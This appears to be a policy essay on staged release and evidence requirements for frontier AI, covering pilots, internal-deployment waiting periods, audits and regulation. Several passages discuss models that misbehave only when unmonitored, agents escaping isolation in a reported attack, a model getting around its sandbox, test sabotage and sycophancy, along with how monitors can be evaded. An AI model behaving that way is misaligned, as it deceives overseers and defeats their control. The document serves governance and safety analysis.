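The restricted release could not supply all the evidence needed for general release. Glasswing's participants were companies protecting their own software, so their use showed what the model could do for skilled defenders but little about how criminals would try to get around its safeguards. Anthropic needed separate evidence that the safeguards would withstand those attempts. A pilot can provide that evidence only if it includes people who attack the system, such as paid red teamers.

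ARI praises Anthropic's restraint but points out that it was voluntary and that current rules would do little to ensure that the next developer does the same.

### Harms that appear only at scale

A pilot can miss the harm it is meant to find because it has few users. With k agents, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that could interact. A pilot with 100 of an eventual 10,000 agents has 4,950 pairs, about 0.01% of the roughly 50 million in the full release. Harms can also come from many organisations using the same model. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's screening tool can apply elsewhere, but may find no job if every employer uses the same tool.

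CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that dangerous capabilities may become apparent only when a system operates in complex real-world conditions, and concludes that regulators should also act earlier, before development. The same premise supports expanding use gradually after release, because a developer that goes from 100 agents to 10,000 in one step has no chance to see a problem growing.

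One remedy is to treat the number of agents that can communicate as an affordance with its own limit. A developer with 10,000 customers could keep each customer's agents separate and test larger groups on an isolated network. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated, so the developer would first need good evidence that agents can't get out of the test network. An isolated test isn't realistic for effects on a whole labour market, so there the developer has to rely on slow growth and on studies by people outside the company.

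### Models that behave differently when watched

Close monitoring makes a pilot safer but may weaken the evidence from it, because a model that can detect that it is in a trial might behave well until the restrictions loosen.

Suppose that before the pilot there is a 90% chance that a model is safe, an 8% chance that it misbehaves openly, and a 2% chance that it misbehaves only when its inputs suggest that it is not being monitored. If a model that misbehaves openly always fails the pilot, a clean result rules out that possibility. The chance that the model is safe rises to about 97.8%, and the chance that it misbehaves only when apparently unmonitored rises from 2% to about 2.2%. A longer pilot would not change these figures, because a model of the last kind passes every time.

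The developer can reduce the problem by keeping the same monitors in every stage, so that a model that would misbehave only when unmonitored never has the opportunity. These monitors cost money to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system for tool use takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Monitoring also has to stop serious actions before they cause harm, not just record them.

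The conditions for widening can also include evidence that doesn't come from the pilot's record. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception lists four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
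3. It never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The first claim addresses a possible cause of hidden misbehaviour, so good behaviour during the trial isn't enough to support it. The fourth claim would be hard to support for the hypothetical office agent, because people can read little of its reasoning. That would be a good reason to keep the agent in an early stage even if its record were perfect.

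### Weights that nobody can recall

Staged release relies on the developer being able to stop the release. A developer gives up that ability when it publishes a model's weights, because users can then ignore the licence's expiry date and remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights is therefore a single, irreversible step, even if other stages come before it.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first run the model on its own servers. That stage would show which tasks attract misuse and which safeguards fail. It would not show what happens without those safeguards, so the evidence for publication has to cover the most dangerous version that someone could make from the weights. If the hosted model was safe only because of its filters, even a perfect safety record would not justify publishing the weights.

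OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the least capable version to the most capable. It couldn't recall a version once released, but it could learn from each release before making the next. This approach works if harm increases gradually with model size, but it offers less protection if a dangerous ability appears suddenly in the largest version.

Other developers also limit how long a staged release can help. In August 2019, two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of the full GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. ARI expects the most worrying capabilities of Mythos to spread similarly, through competitors, open-weight models and unauthorised distillation. A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it to repair software, but the developer can't count on the delay lasting until it has all the evidence.

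### Risks that begin inside the company

A company's own staff may have used a model for months before the first outside users get access. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that internal use could pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing the weights could be dangerous because someone might steal them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

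Delaying only a model's public release can make matters worse. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, well before Glasswing began. The post tentatively opposes delaying a public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Otherwise, a company might use an unreleased, poorly understood model to build its successor, while outsiders fall further behind in understanding what the technology can do. The post accepts that a public delay probably reduces misuse in the short term.

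Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, goes further and would limit companies to publicly released models for their research. This would remove the incentive to keep the best model internal. It could also create pressure to release models early, since waiting would not benefit the company's research.

Several proposals would add a stage before internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) called for legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. He suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by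 at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, details how such a rule could work. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. It can then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The required wait would start at 10 days and could later rise to 90. The hash prevents the developer from testing one version and using another. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

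Wang would let the developer continue training during the wait. Pausing training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and their research methods would keep improving during the pause, so capabilities could jump when training resumed. The rule covers a model family once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. That comparison model changes only when another model completes a wait, so a developer could not avoid the rule through a series of small improvements. But the rule would not cover a new architecture with the same capabilities, and neither would Amodei's version.

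The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers tentative ideas for US regulation. One, as Wang quotes it, would limit AI research to models trained at least nine months earlier. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, researchers would be using models with time horizons about 18% as long as those of the newest models. Nine months would be a much larger sacrifice than two weeks, but it would leave time to find problems that develop slowly.

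Waiting periods are meant to slow research and make time for tests, and the proposals differ in how well they do each. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimated, with high uncertainty, that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months.

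Even a short wait could help with testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* cites AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, according to which assessing "substantially novel systems" often takes at least 20 business days. Sixty calendar days contain about 43 business days, enough to run the tests, fix a problem and run them again. Fourteen calendar days contain 10 business days, which may be enough for an incremental update if the developer has the tests ready, but is too short for a new design by this standard.

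Anthropic has also moved its next pretraining run from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, according to Amodei in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company has paused the general release of new advanced models as well, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lifland's model suggests that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. That estimate covers only the lost time, and the six weeks could be worth more if Anthropic improves its security before there are new weights to steal.

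OpenAI's 2026 limits on internal use of its models are the closest existing example of a prototype licence for internal work, although OpenAI set them itself. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which workloads could safely resume. In August, it added restrictions for Astra, a model it suspected had critical hacking ability. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all the model's agentic uses.

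Under its monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure environments before other workloads. That order makes sense for a prototype because the other workloads depend on the evidence this research produces.

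OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company ran smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were in place. Astra began to reach users in early September, according to Fortune (2026), about a month after the restrictions were announced.

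OpenAI published its security requirements in some detail, but said less about how much evidence of alignment would be enough to resume the largest run. The problem is widespread. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a search for published criteria for ending a pause that turned up mostly phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level". The main exception was a set of security levels for protecting weights. The post also notes that OpenAI had earlier paused internal use of a model that got around its sandbox, and restored access weeks later.

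The same post describes a scheme by Alaga and Schuett that sets a higher threshold for resuming than for pausing. A developer might pause an agent when its monitors find fewer than 90% of planted cases, and resume only when they find at least 95%. With a single threshold of 90%, a slightly better test result the next day could lead the developer to restart the agent by chance, before anyone had fixed the monitors.

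## Arguments for and against different evidence requirements

The case for demanding more new evidence about a novel system than about an incremental update runs as follows:

1. Every system should meet the same risk standard.
2. Evidence about a similar system counts towards showing that a new system meets it.
3. Less such evidence exists for a novel system.
4. A novel system therefore needs more new evidence.

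A rough formula shows what the conclusion takes for granted. Let T be the total evidence needed to show that a system meets the standard, K the evidence about its predecessor, and s the share of K that carries over. The developer then has to produce new evidence of

N = T − sK.

Evidence doesn't come in units, but suppose that T is 100 and K is 90. An update with s = 0.8 needs 28 units of new evidence, and a novel system with s = 0.2 needs 82. This comparison holds T fixed. A novel system too weak to do much harm might have a T of 20 and need only 2 new units, while a far more capable update with a T of 150 would need 78. So we can conclude only that novelty raises the burden when everything else is equal.

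### Testing the premises

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that US law is far more lenient towards familiar risks than new ones. Before an agency can tighten the rules for an old hazard, it usually has to show that the harm is significant, and it often has to consider what the industry can afford. The maker of a new pesticide or reactor, by contrast, has to prove that the product is safe, and the agency can refuse approval simply because it doesn't know. Many products are neither "acceptably safe" nor "unacceptably hazardous", and these are allowed to stay if they are old but kept out if they are new.

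This is a serious objection, because a heavier burden of proof can in effect become a stricter safety standard. If a regulator demands 95% confidence that a new model is safe but never assesses how confident it can be in the models already in use, it will reject some designs that are safer than the ones they would replace. The premise holds only if the regulator applies the same test to deployed models and withdraws those that fail.

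Nobody knows how badly a novel system could fail, which already makes it harder for the developer to reach the required confidence. Others might say the system should also face a stricter limit on risk for this reason, but that would count the same uncertainty twice.

The premise that evidence from similar systems counts is harder to reject, but it is easy to overestimate how much it counts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes "configuration drift", in which the weights stay the same while the prompts, filters, tools or routing between models change. An audit of one configuration may then be weak evidence about another. If evidence can fail to carry over between two uses of the same weights, a developer should be even more careful about relying on it when the weights differ. Evidence from a similar system can also count against a release. An update to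 a model known to sabotage its tests needs stronger evidence of safety than a model about which nothing is known.

Whether less evidence exists for a novel system depends on what "novel" means. If it means that a change has broken an assumption of the old safety case, then less evidence exists almost by definition, and the hard part is finding out which assumptions broke. If it means a new architecture, there are exceptions. DiffusionGemma had an unusual design but kept much of Gemma 4's network and was about as easy to monitor. Conversely, the sycophantic GPT-4o update had a familiar design, but the existing tests missed its fault. The first definition gives the better argument, but a regulator needs expertise to apply it.

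### Capability and stakes

Others argue that the evidence required should depend on what a system can do and how much harm it could cause, whatever its design. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind come close to this with their capability thresholds. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants US law to do the same. Current laws mostly rely on training compute, so two models with identical capabilities can fall under different rules. The number of models above California's compute threshold is also growing quickly. One projection puts it at roughly 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

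The best argument for basing evidence requirements on a model's capabilities rather than its novelty is that a cyberattack does its victim the same harm whether the model used has a conventional or a new architecture. This approach also spares small experimental models from tests designed for dangerous ones.

Capability and stakes largely determine T in the formula, but not s. A developer that ignores s may misjudge capability itself, because low scores on a new kind of system are hard to interpret. The capability-based view therefore conflicts with the main argument only if its supporters think design never matters to the evidence.

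Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

### A full assessment of every release

Another option is to give every release the same full assessment, but few people seem to argue for exactly that. The closest proposal is Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. It would require large developers to test their frontier models, publish regular risk reports and have an independent evaluator review both. It would also let the government block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It would not, however, require anything close to a full assessment before each fine-tune.

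If every release gets the same full assessment, nobody has to decide which changes are small, and a developer gains nothing by understating a change. It would also test assumptions that nobody thought to list.

Reviewing every release in depth would take only about six full-time reviewers for one risk in one product line. This estimate assumes a release every 15 working days, or about 17 a year, and that each review needs as much staff time as the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, which took roughly 78 working days spread over three months. Covering the EU code's four risks across ten such product lines would take about 240 reviewers, and people with the right skills are scarce.

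Delay is the bigger problem. If each review still took three months, about four releases would be waiting at any moment. A repair to a faulty filter would have to wait too, and letting urgent repairs go first would again require somebody to decide which changes were minor.

### Regulating the developer

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced general-purpose AI research. A covered developer might have to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, including those still in training. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or add a substantial risk of severe harm. This duty would apply whether the company called the result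 a new model, a modification or a new scaffold.

The strongest reason for this approach is that many risks do not come from a single model. A developer might remove dangerous biological data from its most capable agent but keep a weaker model that has the data, and the two could be dangerous together. A thief might steal the method for building a powerful model without accessing any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. This seldom happens to a drug after it leaves the factory.

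Brundage and colleagues favour company-wide audits for similar reasons. An auditor who examines only the flagship product may miss an internal tool with much wider permissions. Another reason is that the second of their four levels of audit takes months at least, so the company might replace a model before its audit ended. Findings about the company's safety practices could still apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan also contributed to this paper, so it isn't fully independent support for their view.

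A company could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to deal with such tricks, which would be obvious among so few companies. They admit that they have no very good answer to the problem of smaller developers whose models become dangerous.

Regulating the developer settles who must report and when, but somebody still has to decide whether a gain in capability is "substantial", and even a developer with excellent practices must decide how much testing a looped transformer needs before release. This approach is compatible with asking for more evidence about a novel system.

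### Entrenching current designs

Stricter evidence requirements for novel systems could protect today's architectures from competition, including from designs built to be safer or easier to inspect. Huber describes how this happens with pesticides. If the required tests cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million, the maker will never submit the product for approval, however safe it is. High fixed costs also favour big products, since it is cheaper to get approval for one large power plant than for two half its size. An AI developer might respond by combining several design changes in one release, which would make it harder for testers to trace a problem to its cause.

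The best evidence on how much longer novel products wait for approval comes from medical devices. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in US approval than those that followed. It also found that small firms were less likely to be the first to bring a new kind of device to market. A similar delay would be far more damaging in AI because, at the pace METR estimates, the leading models' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete) would quadruple in that time.

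Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that after the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its rules for some established types of device, new technologies of those types increased in number and quality, most of all among smaller and less experienced firms. This supports the claim that approval costs hold back innovation. But the improvement was in established types of device, so lighter rules for AI updates might also draw investment towards familiar designs.

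In Europe, a longer assessment uses up part of a device's patent term. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports a more recent estimate, from a model in which three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort by about 13%. That figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and AI developers rely less on patents than on reaching the market early.

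The 2017 study also partly answers the objection. The approval delay had little to do with how technologically novel a device was, and publishing objective guidelines shortened it. An earlier version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* estimated that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40% once regulators specified the content of applications. If AI works similarly, a regulator could remove much of the delay without changing the standard by publishing in advance what evidence it wants when a given assumption breaks. A developer planning a new recurrent model would then know before training that it had to measure how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning.

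The objection also assumes that the delayed designs are safer, but some will not be. For example, slowing designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read could protect developers' ability to supervise their models. If the evidence required depended on which assumptions behind earlier safety evidence a design broke, these designs would be treated differently from designs that are easy to inspect. A model built for easy inspection would still need new capability tests, but its developer could use monitoring to make a stronger safety case. The hardest case is a small company with a safer design and little money for tests. A prototype licence would help it by spreading the cost over several stages, with early customers paying for some of them.

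### Calling a large change small

Lighter rules for updates give developers a reason to describe a large change as a small one, and under most current rules the developer is the first to judge which it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a rule based on training compute leaves open, such as whether to count the computation used to generate training data, or the part of a failed run that the developer had to repeat. A developer can stay below the limit without lying by choosing the answers that favour it. It can also divide one large change into several releases.

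Changing the wording of a rule has limited benefits. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while principles adapt better. It recommends starting mainly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as knowledge improves. Starting with principles seems to conflict with the finding that clear guidelines shorten approval. A regulator could get some of the benefits of both by classifying changes according to a principle, such as whether they break an assumption of the safety case, and using specific rules for the tests that follow.

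### An unproven baseline

Comparing an update with a deployed model can establish the update's safety only if the deployed model is safe. Huber noticed the same weakness in US food law, which gave special treatment to substances that scientists generally regarded as safe in the late 1950s. The EU code similarly accepts models from before July 2025 as references.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the deployed model meets the standard and 95% confident that the update adds no significant risk. The chance that both are true is between 75% and 80%. Better comparison tests could raise the 95%, but they could never justify more than 80% confidence in the updated model. A regulator that requires 95% confidence would first need better evidence about the deployed model.

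A developer might reply that refusing the update achieves nothing, because people will keep using the old model, and that replacing it with one that is no worse does no harm. This is a good argument when use stays the same. But if a model causes one serious harm per million sessions, and a cheaper successor with the same rate attracts 300 million sessions instead of 100 million, the expected number of harms rises from 100 to 300. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that regulators could set thresholds by impact, for example by the number of commercial users. Such a threshold could require a new review of a model whose use had grown substantially, even if the model had not been updated.

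The reply also assumes that the only choice is between the old model and the new one. If the old model is unsafe, the regulator could restrict both.

### Independent classification

An outside body could decide which changes are small, which is the most direct answer to mislabelling. European railways provide a useful list of criteria. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that changes part of the railway in a way that affects safety must consider:

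- the worst credible result if the changed system fails
- how novel the change is, both for the industry and for the company itself
- its complexity
- whether the company would be unable to monitor it and step in
- whether the company would be unable to reverse it
- all recent safety-related changes that it had judged not to be significant.

These criteria would work well for AI. A company's first looped transformer would count as novel for that company even if a rival had sold one for months. Publishing a model's weights would score badly on reversibility, and less readable reasoning would score badly on monitoring. The last criterion prevents a company from avoiding scrutiny by splitting a change into smaller ones. The rule also requires a reference system to have proved acceptably safe in use, which is more demanding than requiring it to be on the market.

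However, the railway company applies the criteria itself, and an independent assessor is involved only if the company decides that the change is significant. Most AI rules have the same weakness. To remove it, an AI regulator would have to involve the assessor before the change is classified.

Assessing the size of every change would take expert time at each release, and assessors would need confidential details about training. They would also have no agreed test, because Brundage and colleagues report no consensus on how large a change should invalidate an old certificate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in an OpenAI governance proposal, which was much less specific about measurement methods, thresholds and assessors than about overriding other laws. An assessor chosen and paid by the developer may also learn to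 classify changes as small.

### Random full reviews

A cheaper answer to mislabelling is to let developers classify their own changes and give a random sample of updates a full review. Let S be what a developer saves by calling a large change small, q the chance of a review, w the chance that the review exposes the mistake, and F the penalty. Honest classification pays if

qwF > S.

If mislabelling an update saves a company $5 million, reviews expose it 80% of the time and the penalty is $50 million, the regulator has to review more than 12.5% of updates to make mislabelling unprofitable. Anthropic proposes penalties tied to a company's global revenue. A penalty of 1% would be $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and the regulator would then need to review just over 3% of updates.

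Random reviews would also catch honest mistakes, though a small sample is a poor measure of how common they are. If 20 reviews found no wrongly classified update, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The regulator has to choose between reviewing before release, which delays some harmless updates, and reviewing afterwards, when a dangerous update may already have millions of users. Brundage and colleagues suggest a narrower check, in which auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests to see whether it ran them as described. This costs less but can't reveal a risk that the developer never tested for.

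### A fixed baseline that expires

Comparing each release with one fixed model stops small losses from adding up. If that model has had a full assessment, this also answers the objection about unproven baselines. The developer must pay for that assessment and for keeping the old model available.

The baseline also becomes less useful as capability grows, because matching the refusal reliability of last year's model is weak evidence that a far more capable model's refusals are good enough. A sensible rule would give the baseline an expiry date, after which the developer would choose a newer model and assess it in full. Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates state the model version, safety settings and type of deployment they cover, and lapse when any of these changes materially. Under a similar rule, a model would stop serving as the baseline as soon as one of the reasons for trusting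 it no longer held.

### Deeper access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could also get more access when a release changes more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and written reasoning, including from versions with fewer safeguards | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
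| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, and the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also the model's full internal activity and direct access to its filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, because they can train the model to reveal abilities that ordinary questions do not. It helps most when the baseline is unproven, since evaluators learn about the model itself and not only how it differs from another. It also makes mislabelling harder if evaluators receive enough information about training to see what changed.

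Giving outside evaluators more access takes staff time, can delay releases and creates a risk of leaks. Even the token probabilities available at AL2 can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage these risks with secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and controls used in other industries, and that AL2 is already feasible. The feasibility of AL3 is less certain, because no outside evaluator had tried it on a leading closed model when they wrote.

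The time requirements may be the hardest to meet. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and even AL1 takes longer than the recent gaps between Gemini Flash models. A developer could give evaluators the full 20 days by sharing an early version, but further training might make the released model different from the one they tested.

The suggested uses depend on capability, so a model with a new architecture and ordinary scores might get only AL1. Yet evaluators may most need to examine the internals of such a model. If the safety case for the previous model relied on reading that model's reasoning, and the new design makes this harder, the developer should offer AL3 access even if no benchmark score has changed.
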